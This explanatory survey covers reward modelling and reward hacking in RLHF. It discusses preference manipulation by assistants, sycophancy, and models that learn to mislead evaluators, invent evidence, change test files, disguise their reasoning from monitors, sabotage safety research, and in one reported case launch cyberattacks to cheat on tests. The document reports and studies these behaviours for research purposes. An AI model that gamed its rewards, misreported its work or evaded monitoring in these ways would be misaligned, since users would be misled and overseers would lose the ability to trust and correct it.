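Suppose someone asks the health assistant to help them drink less. The assistant can remind them of their goal, or it can tell them that their drinking is nothing to worry about, after which they no longer want to cut down. The table shows each policy's score under the person's preferences before and after such a change in what they want, where having no assistant scores 0.

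| Policy | Rated by the starting preferences | Rated by the changed preferences | Preferences the person ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remind | 5 | −2 | Starting |
| Soothe | −5 | 8 | Changed |
| No assistant | 0 | 0 | Starting |

If the company scores each policy by the preferences the person had at the start, reminding wins by 5 to −5. If it asks people afterwards, soothing wins by 8 to 5, because the people the assistant soothed have changed their minds and give an 8, while those it reminded still have their starting preferences and give a 5. Every rating in the table is sincere and accurate, so measuring them more precisely would not settle the choice.

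Carroll and colleagues argue that standard RLHF resembles scoring afterwards, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. The resemblance is weaker for the health company's paid raters, who spend two minutes on an answer to someone else's question and have little time to change their views. It is much stronger when a company trains on ratings that users give at the end of a conversation.

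Adding up people's satisfaction at each moment can also favour changing their preferences. In another of the paper's examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing them would turn him into someone who does. The first one scores −100 and each later one +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, showing him conspiracy theories has the higher total from the third step on. Short horizons aren't safe in general either. A system that looks only one step ahead would leave Bob alone, but it might learn to show clickbait, which raises engagement today and reduces trust later.

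The company could instead fix the reward to each user's starting preferences. This protects Bob if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he already believes in them when the company measures his preferences, the system will be optimised to keep him believing them, even if he later has doubts. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Retraining may not undo it, because Bob would confirm that he likes what he sees. For the same reason, even if a company regularly collects new ratings from its own users, those ratings may reflect preferences that its assistant helped to form.

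### Evidence from training on user feedback

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked whether they should do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The simulation assumed that those who went ahead would enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, and more users went ahead. This experiment is the closest to the examples of Alice and Bob, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up is unrealistic.

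In another setting, simulated therapy users already wanted encouragement for harmful habits and gave good ratings when they got it. Even when only 2% of users rated this way, the model learned to encourage their habits while treating everyone else appropriately. It identified these users from descriptions of their character, even when the descriptions did not call them gullible.

Williams and colleagues found no reliable fix. Drawing up to 75% of the training data from safety datasets did little to reduce the harm. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped. But in a setting where travel bookings failed, the assistant trained on filtered data learned to talk users out of booking instead of claiming that the bookings had succeeded. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) often showed little difference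 between the trained models and the original.

The experiments involved no real users, and the models were small even for 2024. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported a live test at Meta. They trained a reward model to predict whether users would give a reply a "Love" reaction, which about one reply in a thousand received. They combined this reward with separate ones for helpfulness and safety. Compared with a model trained without the new reward, Love reactions rose by 9.7% when it had a small weight and by 28% when that weight was tripled.

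Scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Optimising too hard for Love reactions could also lead the model to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often gave Love reactions as they ended a conversation, so a fond goodbye was an easy way to get one. Han and colleagues confirm that training on real users' reactions can produce unwanted behaviour. Their results don't show that users' preferences changed, because the model may only have learned when people tend to give Love reactions.

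One response is to measure more than a user's immediate reaction. The method in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts several user behaviours over several time periods, so developers can penalise the ones that suggest the model is exploiting the reward. Later behaviour can reveal a loss of trust that the immediate reaction would miss. But users may also keep returning because they have become dependent on the assistant, so developers still have to decide which behaviours are good signs.

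There is also some evidence that a model's influence on people can last. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that manipulative replies still affected people's behaviour a week later, and that people exposed repeatedly recovered less. Appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects. Such lasting effects make it more plausible that an assistant could shift the preferences a company later trains it on. To show the whole process, researchers would need to follow real users while a model is trained on their feedback over several rounds, and compare them with people using an unchanged model.

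### Whose preferences, and at what time?

Even a company that could measure every change in a person's preferences would have to decide which preferences to count. This is like choosing between the preferences of people who disagree, except that the assistant can affect what the person later prefers, and so how they rate its responses.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either rewards undesirable influence in some cases or makes the assistant too cautious to be much use. One objective counts the preferences people would have had without the assistant. This rules out helping people improve on those preferences, which are also hard to determine. It may not prevent harm either. In an example the paper borrows from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but an assistant that served this ambition would lead him into a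 life he would hate.

The most cautious objective allows a policy only if it is at least as good as having no assistant under every set of preferences the person could have. In the drinking example, reminding fails this test because the changed person would rate it at −2, and soothing fails because the starting person rates it at −5. Only having no assistant passes. Few people would accept this result, since the person asked for help and would get none.

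Ruling out all influence would also be a mistake. Teachers and therapists change what people want, often for the better, and someone may use an assistant for that purpose. A patient who refuses insulin because of a false belief about its effects may accept it after a clear explanation. If the company scored the explanation by the patient's earlier preferences, it would penalise good medical advice.

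We can't distinguish such cases from manipulation by the numbers alone. Suppose the person in the table is worried about a harmless mole and asks the assistant to remind them to check it every hour. The ratings could be the same as before, with reminders at 5 and reassurance at −5 until the person changes their mind, but this time reassurance is the right answer. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that a different story can make the influence in their own examples seem welcome without changing the mathematics.

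The two stories differ in how the change comes about. The reassurance about the mole is true and the person can check it with a doctor, while the reassurance about drinking hides a risk. Some researchers now measure the process as well as the outcome. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India, which record how often a model uses manipulative techniques and how participants' beliefs and behaviour change. Such measurements can show that an assistant misled someone who is now happy with it, which that person's rating would not reveal. People would still disagree about some cases, such as an assistant that uses true but frightening stories to get someone to stop drinking.

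## How do models game a learned reward?

A model games a learned reward by exploiting a flaw that favours a specific behaviour, such as inventing clinical studies. When raters have no time to look up a study, an invented one earns as many points as a real one, and inventing a study is easier than finding one that supports the answer. Gaming differs from neglecting something the reward leaves out. The health company's reward ignores what a treatment costs, so training may push the assistant towards more expensive or cheaper treatments, depending on what else earns points.

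A model can game a reward without intending to, because training reinforces whatever scores well. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes early examples from simple systems. A simulated boat went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of finishing its race, and a digital claw fooled a human observer by hovering in front of the ball it was supposed to grab. Those systems found their tricks more or less by accident, but recent models can show more awareness. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, which evaluates AI models, reports that some models exploited bugs in its scoring code but disavowed such strategies when asked about them.

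Wang and colleagues sort reward hacks by what they exploit. They argue that as models become more capable, the target shifts from surface features of an answer to the evaluator and finally to the environment where scoring takes place. But capable models still exploit surface features.

### Features that accompany good answers

Length is the best-known surface feature to earn a bonus from learned rewards. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 experiment in which training on a reward fitted to StackExchange votes led a model to write lengthy answers of lower quality. Researchers can test for such a bonus by changing only one feature of an answer and checking whether the score changes too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses rewritten answers to look for bonuses for length, lists, jargon, vagueness and flattery.

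*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) estimated the size of such bonuses in an open reward model with 435 million parameters. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the texts in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset for 19 features, and a regression estimated how many points each feature adds when the others stay the same. Harmlessness added 2.09 points and eloquence 0.81, on a scale from −8.5 to 6.2. Eloquence therefore makes up for more than a third of the points a text loses by being harmful. Before its training on HH-RLHF, the reward model added 1.40 points for eloquence and subtracted 0.85 for harmlessness, so training on the human comparisons improved it a great deal but left a bonus for eloquence.

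Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a bonus of 0.81 means raters would prefer the more eloquent of two otherwise equal answers 69% of the time. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy would give that answer about 3,300 times as often as the other. The true bonus may be smaller, since eloquent texts may also be better in ways the 19 labels did not cover.

In 26% of pairs, the reward model gave the higher score to the text that raters had rejected, and rewriting texts in a more positive tone often made its errors worse. Some of these disagreements probably come from doubtful labels. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the raters on only 34% of the pairs that the reward model got wrong both before and after training, compared with 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both times.

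A reward can also favour something that nobody would think to test. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why ChatGPT started to mention goblins and gremlins. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, and OpenAI had trained its models with a reward for that style. When OpenAI compared outputs for the same task, this reward tended to favour those with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as other responses.

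The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy setting, although the reward never applied to them. OpenAI then used some of the models' outputs as training examples, which reinforced it. Employees checked the word counts in November 2025 and saw that "goblin" had become 175% more common after the launch of GPT-5.1, but the rise did not seem alarming. By the time they found the cause, GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it had the same habit. The word does little harm, and people notice it because it is so odd in an answer about software, but the effect of a bonus for sounding slightly too certain would be much harder to spot.

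### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy exploits people's wish to hear that they are right, but raters may reward it even if they judge only accuracy. Suppose that people who state a belief in a health question are right 80% of the time, while the assistant on its own would be right 70% of the time. Agreeing with everyone would raise the assistant's accuracy to 80%, so a reward model trained on accurate judgements can learn to reward agreement. But the assistant would then be wrong whenever the person was mistaken, which is when they most need a correct answer. Raters who enjoy agreement for its own sake would further increase the reward for it.

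*Beyond the Black Box*, by Siegel and Turpin, describes an experiment at Scale AI on what models do when training rewards agreement. Some questions included a cue, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believed the answer was A, and training rewarded the cued answer even when it was wrong. Models learned to choose that answer. Their written reasoning argued for it, usually without mentioning the professor, so a rater would have seen what looked like an ordinary argument. Models trained to admit the cue's influence almost always did so, but a model can admit the influence and still follow the cue. Because the experiment always rewarded the cued answer, it cannot show how often real raters reward agreement.

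Increasing a model's size does not reliably reduce sycophancy. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews several studies in which sycophancy increased with size. In one, a preprint on models that answer questions about images, sycophancy rose from 72.4% to 95.3% between the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions, while reliance on shortcuts in the language fell from 27.5% to 4.7%. Another study found that inexpensive synthetic training data reduces sycophancy.

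Canale also measured how the effort needed to correct sycophancy grows with model size, using models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The best estimate was that effort grows as size to the power 0.89, so a model 144 times as large needs about 83 times the effort. An exponent above 1 would mean that effort grows faster than size. Canale classes the result as undetermined, and the measurements cover one family of models and one training method.

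### Errors that raters cannot catch

Wen and colleagues asked whether preference training makes a model better at a task or only better at convincing people. They used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, the model wrote code that counted as correct only if it passed every test for the problem, an average of 34 tests.

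They trained models with 7 billion parameters using standard reinforcement learning. For the reading task, they tried one reward fitted to human judgements of similar arguments and a general one fitted to user votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. They had too few human judgements to fit a reward for programming, so they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

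Evaluators then judged outputs for 250 questions per task, without knowing whether each output came from before or after training. The 35 readers had three minutes for each answer, with the passage in front of them. The 10 programmers had ten minutes and could run the code.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
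| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. After the models were trained with the task-specific reward, readers chose the wrong one of two options 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code, so the evaluators had not become careless. Most of them still did worse, including 90% of the programmers. When Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

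The trained reading models invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that evaluators found hard to read, so they relied on their own tests, which the code often passed. In one case, its program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, whereas the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

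These were small models, and the size of the effect may be quite different today. Current models are right more often, but they also argue better when they are wrong. More time or expertise would presumably help the evaluators. But the health company's raters have only two minutes, no medical training and no answer key. Without the key, the company would see only the rise in approval and would probably take it for an improvement.

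### The scoring process

A model can also game the automatic tests that developers use as a reward for code, and researchers find this easier to measure. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems that they could game by writing code that handled only the known test cases or by changing the test files. To detect these hacks, the researchers ran extra tests that the agents had not seen, used a language model as a judge, and checked whether the test files had changed. The judge caught clear cases so well that the extra tests added little.

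Telling a model not to cheat may not stop it. Rogero reproduces results from METR in which a model hacked a task 80% of the time. The rate stayed at 80% when the model was asked not to cheat, and was 95% when it was asked to use methods that the task's designer likely intended. None of the prompts tested brought the rate below 70%.

Rogero also collects cases from 2026. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack an early version of one set of programming tasks in about 80% of its attempts. The software company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a coding benchmark, and concluded that 63% of the successes came from retrieving a known solution. When developers blocked one way to find answers, agents often looked for another. In July, OpenAI's models carried out cyberattacks on the AI company Hugging Face and several other victims, apparently to cheat on tests they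 had been assigned.

Most of these cases come from tests, where a hack only distorts a result. During training, a successful hack earns reward, so the model becomes more likely to do it again. Rogero describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, in which researchers gave OpenAI's model o3 conflicting information about what people wanted and what the grading program would reward. The model strongly favoured what the grader would reward, and increasingly so as training went on.

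### From small hacks to wider misconduct

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can learn hacking as a general strategy of looking for whatever satisfies the evaluator with less effort than doing the task would take. If so, harmless hacks in training could lead to harmful behaviour elsewhere.

*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* tested whether training a model on minor reward hacks leads to more harmful ones, using 8,993 tasks written by a language model. Each prompt stated how the reward would be calculated, and the tasks varied in how much harm a hack would do and whether anyone was watching. After training on examples of hacks that did minor harm, a model successfully hacked many more of the tasks where a hack would do serious harm. But all the tasks came from the same source, which makes it easier for hacking to carry over from one to another. Training on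 ready-made examples also differs from letting a model discover hacks for itself.

According to Rogero's summary of Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, learning to hack its reward made a model much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. RLHF removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. A developer who tested the model only in conversation could therefore have concluded that the problem was gone.

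Another change to training, *inoculation prompting*, worked better. Developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. A hack then counts as following instructions, so rewarding it does not teach the model to break rules. Developers can also see where their rewards are open to exploitation. Researchers do not fully understand why the method works, and later work has found gaps in it. The Anthropic researchers recommend using it alongside other safeguards.

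Hacking spreads more readily in some models than in others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes experiments with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Qwen 3 models learned to hack very slowly through reinforcement learning unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for hacks. When the researchers trained on examples instead, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models carried the habit over to new coding problems much more readily than the Qwen models. Applying a result from one model family to another is therefore risky.

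### Auditing a model for hidden habits

In 2025, Marks and colleagues set up an auditing game to test whether researchers could discover reward gaming that a model had learned to hide. As *Diff Mining* (2026) explains, they trained a model to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer. One was that recipes score higher if they include chocolate, even when it is completely inappropriate. They then trained the model to hide these beliefs.

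*Diff Mining* applies a newer method to the same model. The method compares the scores a model gives to possible next words before and after fine-tuning, and lists the words whose scores rose. The list included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that features in another of the false beliefs. Several of the top entries were "AI", which pointed to the theme that all 52 beliefs share. The method requires access to both versions of the model, which a developer has but an outside tester may not.

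Methods that find planted habits may not find habits that arise on their own. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than chance on the misleading programs from Wen and colleagues' own experiment. The planted beliefs in the auditing game were also unusually specific. A word like "chocolate" is a useful clue, but a habit of sounding more certain than the evidence allows might not produce such a distinctive word.

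### Are developers solving the problem?

In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks, including one for reward hacking. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which is based on TechCrunch's reporting, gives reward hacking rates across 25 scenarios that range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rate was 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. Gray Swan's announcement (2026) lists the lowest rates as 0.7% to 9.5%, for five named models from these two companies.

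Gray Swan funds the public tests itself and publishes a policy on conflicts of interest, although OpenAI and Anthropic use its security platform, according to Gray Swan's *Latest News* page. Gray Swan does not explain in its announcement how it built or scored the scenarios. Those details matter because *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, a smaller evaluation with four scenarios, found that results depended heavily on the prompt's wording.

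On an optimistic reading, reward hacking is an ordinary engineering fault that some developers have largely fixed. The wide range of hacking rates supports this reading. Some of the most capable models hack least, which we would not expect if hacking followed inevitably from training capable models on proxies. Rogero also reports general agreement that making tests and training environments harder to exploit reduces hacking.

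On a more sceptical reading, developers have removed only the hacks that somebody tests for. The tracker compares models at a single point in time, so it can't show on its own that hacking rates have fallen. METR's figure of about 80% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gray Swan's 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 come from different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which models that did not hack the standard tasks sometimes hacked harder versions. Studies also disagree about whether more capable models hack more. Two found that they generally do, each with one model family as an exception, while a third found the opposite.

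Twenty-five scenarios are also a small sample of the situations a model may encounter. One hack in a single pass through them would give a rate of 4%, so a figure of 0.8% must come from repeated runs. Repeated runs make the rate more precise for those scenarios but don't measure how often the model hacks in others. If a model hacks in 5% of the situations it meets in use, there is a 28% chance that 25 scenarios picked at random would include none in which it hacks.

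Training can also make hacks harder to see. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can monitor it for hacking. Rogero notes that when developers build the monitor into the reward, models can learn to disguise their reasoning while still hacking. A fall in detected hacking could then mean that models hack less or that they hide it better. Evidence from ordinary use helps here, because nobody designed the situations in advance. The research organisation Transluce examined records of real coding sessions and found many in which the agent oversold its success or weakened the checks on its work, with flagrant or highly consequential cases in nearly 2%.

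The optimistic reading is more convincing for tasks where a program or a careful judge can recognise a hack, since developers can then find the flaw and train against it. It is much weaker for the kind of gaming that Wen and colleagues measured, where the model persuades the person checking its work. The health company could learn little from a low rate of hacking on coding scenarios about how often its assistant invents clinical studies, and would need someone to look the studies up.

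## Can a better reward close the gap?

Each failure so far involves a flaw in a particular reward. The health company's reward overrates invented studies because raters had no time to look them up, and giving raters more time would improve it. An engineer could argue that developers should keep improving the reward until its remaining errors stop mattering.

Of the remedies already discussed, retraining and reweighting help keep the reward accurate as the policy changes, and Nash learning handles judgements that no single score can reproduce. Other remedies limit the search for high scores, make the scores more conservative, or find and correct the reward's mistakes. Developers can also replace the learned reward with a more exact one.

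### Limiting the search

A developer can keep a flawed reward and optimise it less, by stopping early or by limiting the policy's divergence from the starting model. Aouad and colleagues' law gives a rate at which that limit can grow with the amount of data. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw and colleagues work out what such a limit can guarantee.

They call a reward a proxy if its scores correlate with the true reward across the starting model's answers. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the starting model. A policy can easily avoid hacking in this sense and still give flawed answers. In the earlier example where the flaw does not affect value, best-of-100 raises average value from 0 to 1.6, so it would not count as hacking, even though 9.5% of its answers contain the flaw.

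Write r for the learned reward, R for the true reward and ρ for their correlation. J is a policy's average reward and σ is the standard deviation across the starting model's answers. The guarantee is

$$\frac{J_R(\pi)-J_R(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{J_r(\pi)-J_r(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{\sigma_r}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]-1$$

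The left side is the gain in true reward. The right side increases with the gain in score and decreases with the chi-squared divergence, which grows far more than KL divergence when a rare answer becomes common. If the once-in-a-billion harmful answer from the earlier KL example grows to half of the policy's answers, the KL divergence is about 10 and the chi-squared divergence is about 250 million.

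The guarantee holds only if the policy never gives an answer that has zero probability under the starting model. Using the guarantee also requires knowing ρ, which means measuring the true reward on a sample of the starting model's answers.

The bound is easy to calculate for a *quantiliser*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. It picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of the starting model's answers instead of returning the highest-scoring one. No answer becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, and the chi-squared divergence is 1/q − 1. The table shows the guaranteed change in true reward, in standard deviations, if scores are normally distributed. A correlation of 0.71 matches the earlier example in which value and error contribute equally to the score.

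| Pick at random from | χ² | Guaranteed change if ρ = 0.71 | Guaranteed change if ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 1 | +0.13 | +0.40 |
| Top 10% | 9 | −0.52 | +0.50 |
| Top 1% | 99 | −6.18 | −1.86 |

A negative number means the bound can't rule out harm, not that harm is likely. If the errors are normal and independent of value, picking from the top 10% at ρ = 0.71 raises true reward by 1.24 standard deviations. The bound is lower because it allows for any error with the same correlation, including one that makes some terrible answers score highest.

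A quantiliser also limits how common a flaw can become, even if nobody knows about the flaw. If one answer in 1,000 cites an invented study, picking from the top 10% can raise that to at most 1%. In the earlier example, best-of-16 gives about the same average value but has the flaw in 1.6% of answers, so the quantiliser's advantage is small. The limit weakens over a long task, because an agent that picks from the top 10% of its options at each of five steps can make a particular harmful sequence up to 100,000 times as likely.

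Laidlaw and colleagues tested the chi-squared penalty on a language model, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The starting model scored 16.4 on the true reward. Training without a penalty lowered this to 9.2. Training with the best KL penalty gave 16.8, and the best chi-squared penalty gave 16.9. Both penalties prevented the drop, and the difference between them is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty.

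The form of the penalty mattered more in a simulation of insulin dosing, where the proxy reward gave more weight to the cost of insulin than to the patient's health. A KL penalty on each dosing decision left patients no better off than the starting policy did, because small changes in dose added up to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. A chi-squared penalty on both the policy's decisions and the situations it reached achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. Measuring divergence over decisions alone is equivalent to including situations for a chatbot that gives one answer, but not for an agent that takes many steps.

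In those experiments, the penalty strength reported for each method is the one that scored best on the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that a developer cannot choose the penalty strength this way because the true reward is unknown. Their method assumes a correlation between the proxy and true rewards, then trains the policy against the worst reward consistent with it. This improved worst-case results in their experiments, but they acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the correlation. The values they chose ranged from 0.3 to 0.9 across five tasks.

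Staying close to the starting model also doesn't help when the comparisons come from another source. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, consider a dataset that compares a poor answer with a good one only once. If their true values differ by 1, a rater picks the poor answer 27% of the time, and that label is the only evidence about the pair. They prove that in such cases DPO and several related methods, including one with a chi-squared penalty, can fall more than 0.15 short of the best available policy on a scale from 0 to 1. The chance of this is at least 10%, however many other comparisons the dataset contains. A health company that buys preference data based on another developer's model takes this risk.

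### Ensembles and cautious scores

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes three ways to combine the scores. Suppose five models each give an honest health answer a 4. An answer with an invented study gets a 6 from four of them and a 1 from the fifth. Its mean is 5, so it wins if the company averages the scores. If the company uses the lowest score, the honest answer wins by 4 to 1. The third rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. The variance is 4 for the answer with the invented study and 0 for the honest one, so the honest answer wins if the multiple is above 0.25.

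Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules approximate one formula:

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

The average is over the models' scores, and β is the weight on the KL penalty. The result is roughly the mean score when β is large and roughly the lowest score when β is small. In between, it is close to the mean minus variance/(2β). The score therefore needs to be more cautious when the KL penalty is weaker. The invented study scores 2.6 when β is 1.

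None of these rules helps if all five models give the invented study a 6. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found several kinds of reward hacking that survived in ensembles because every member made similar errors. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning, but even separate pretraining did not eliminate the problem.

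Later work explains how much shared errors cost. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of c, averaging them reduces the variance of the error as much as averaging this many independent judges:

$$J_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\,c}$$

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) reports that a panel of four judges was worth about 1.5 independent ones. That implies a correlation between judges of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8 independent ones. Afrin and Shihab also show that the bound on how far the winning answer's score overstates its quality grows with √(log K / J_eff), where K is the number of answers searched and J_eff is the number of independent judges the panel is worth. By that formula, the bound is about the same for the four-judge panel searching 1,000 answers as for one judge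 searching 100, so the larger search cancels the panel's benefit.

A developer can't detect a shared error from the scores alone. Suppose all five judges in an ensemble give an answer a 6. Its true quality might be 6, or it might be 2 with every judge overrating it by 4. The scores are the same in both cases, so the developer needs evidence from outside the ensemble to tell which is true.

In one test, five judges scored 32 answers from a very weak model to each of 120 school maths problems. A perfect judge would have found a correct answer to 37% of the problems. Choosing the answer with the highest average score found one for 10%, 2.8 percentage points more than a typical single judge. Ranking answers by their lowest score or penalising disagreement between judges solved 13 problems instead of 12, a difference that could easily be chance. Liu, Sun and Zheng also found that an ensemble helped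 only to a limited extent in their language model experiment.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that training a reasoning model more conservatively on a fixed dataset can increase reward hacking when the model later learns from its own new answers.

Cautious scoring can also account for disagreement among people. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces an answer's reward when the reward model is unsure of the score or human preferences are uncertain. This could stop a policy from strongly favouring one side of the cancer-screening question, but it doesn't settle what the assistant should recommend.

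### Finding the reward's mistakes

Developers can also search for answers that the reward misjudges and ask people to label them. Labelling every answer would cost too much, so they have to choose where to look, which is difficult.

*Targeting Misalignment* (Liu, Khajavi and colleagues, 2025) looks for conflicts between the reward and the starting model. It compares each answer's reward score with how likely the starting model was to write that answer, both relative to other answers to the same prompt. If an answer scores 2 standard deviations above average and its log-probability is 1 standard deviation below average, the conflict is 3. People label the answers with the largest conflicts, and the developer uses those labels to refit the reward and train the policy again. The paper reports that a small number of these labels improved alignment on two tasks. But the method assumes that the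 starting model is mostly sound. If the health assistant's starting model already invented studies often and the reward favoured them, the method would find no conflict.

Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, measured how much an ensemble of five preference models disagreed when predicting which of two answers people prefer. On held-out comparisons, the ensemble was wrong 24.3% of the time overall and 40.6% of the time on the tenth with the most disagreement. They then trained two language models to play a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the other responds. The first model writes an answer, and the second reads it and writes an alternative on which the ensemble will disagree as much as possible. The first learns to write answers that make this difficult.

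The share of comparisons that had high disagreement and that the ensemble also judged wrongly rose from 4.4% before training to 9.6% after. A judgment counted as wrong if it differed from that of another language model, which was used in place of human raters.

It is less clear whether this saves labels. Training also raised the share of comparisons flagged for high disagreement from about 10% to about a third, and the share of flagged comparisons that were errors fell from about 44% to about 30%. Since people would have to label every flagged comparison, the company would find fewer errors per label with the trained models. For clear errors, the share fell less, from about 26% to 22%. The search also missed about half of the trained models' errors, because the ensemble did not disagree enough on them. Formenti and colleagues say it remains to be shown that correcting the errors they find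 would make the ensemble harder to exploit.

As with retraining, the new labels help only if the raters can recognise the mistake, even when the search has picked exactly the right answer for them to label.

### Judges that know how sure they are

A judge is calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often the answers are correct, so that about 80% of the answers it scores 0.8 are correct. Training a policy against the judge can break this match. Suppose a judge scores 1,000 answers 0.9 and 900 of them are correct, so it is calibrated on them. A policy that learns to write only answers like the other 100 would score 0.9 every time and always be wrong.

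In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) measured whether calibration survives training. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on maths problems, using a much larger judge that estimated whether each final answer was correct without seeing the answer key. They had calibrated the judge on 1,024 labelled answers from other models. After 100 training steps, accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for a model trained on the answer key and 72.8% for one trained on random rewards.

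No reward hacking appeared. The judge's average score stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy. But a less well-calibrated judge built on the same language model also stayed below true accuracy, by 9 to 13 points, and the two trained policies did not differ significantly in accuracy. The absence of hacking is therefore weak evidence that calibration prevents it. The run also covered only 25,600 answers, so a flaw that occurs once in a million answers would probably not have shown up.

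Calibration was worse on difficult problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the starting model mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average 0.28 probability of being correct, but only 17% were. On code written by other models, answers that it scored above 0.9 were right 74% of the time. About 100 labels for code reduced the calibration error there, so a developer with labels can correct some of the miscalibration. The experiment used one training run per reward, all on maths, and the researchers work for the company that built the judge.

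### Rubrics and exact checks

A rubric can fix an omission once somebody notices it. The health company could add "says which symptoms need urgent care" or "cites only real studies", and revise the list when medical guidance changes. Rubrics also make trade-offs visible, because someone has to decide how much each item counts.

The judge, the model that applies the rubric, can still make mistakes. Without access to medical journals, it may mark an invented study as real even if the rubric forbids invented studies. Agnihotri and Kapoor note that in DeepSeek-V4 the policy itself serves as the rubric judge, while Kimi K3 uses a judge that writes a rubric and ranks answers in a tournament. Neither developer reports whether the judge's scores are calibrated. When a policy judges its own answers, a false belief that leads it to a wrong answer may also lead it to approve that answer.

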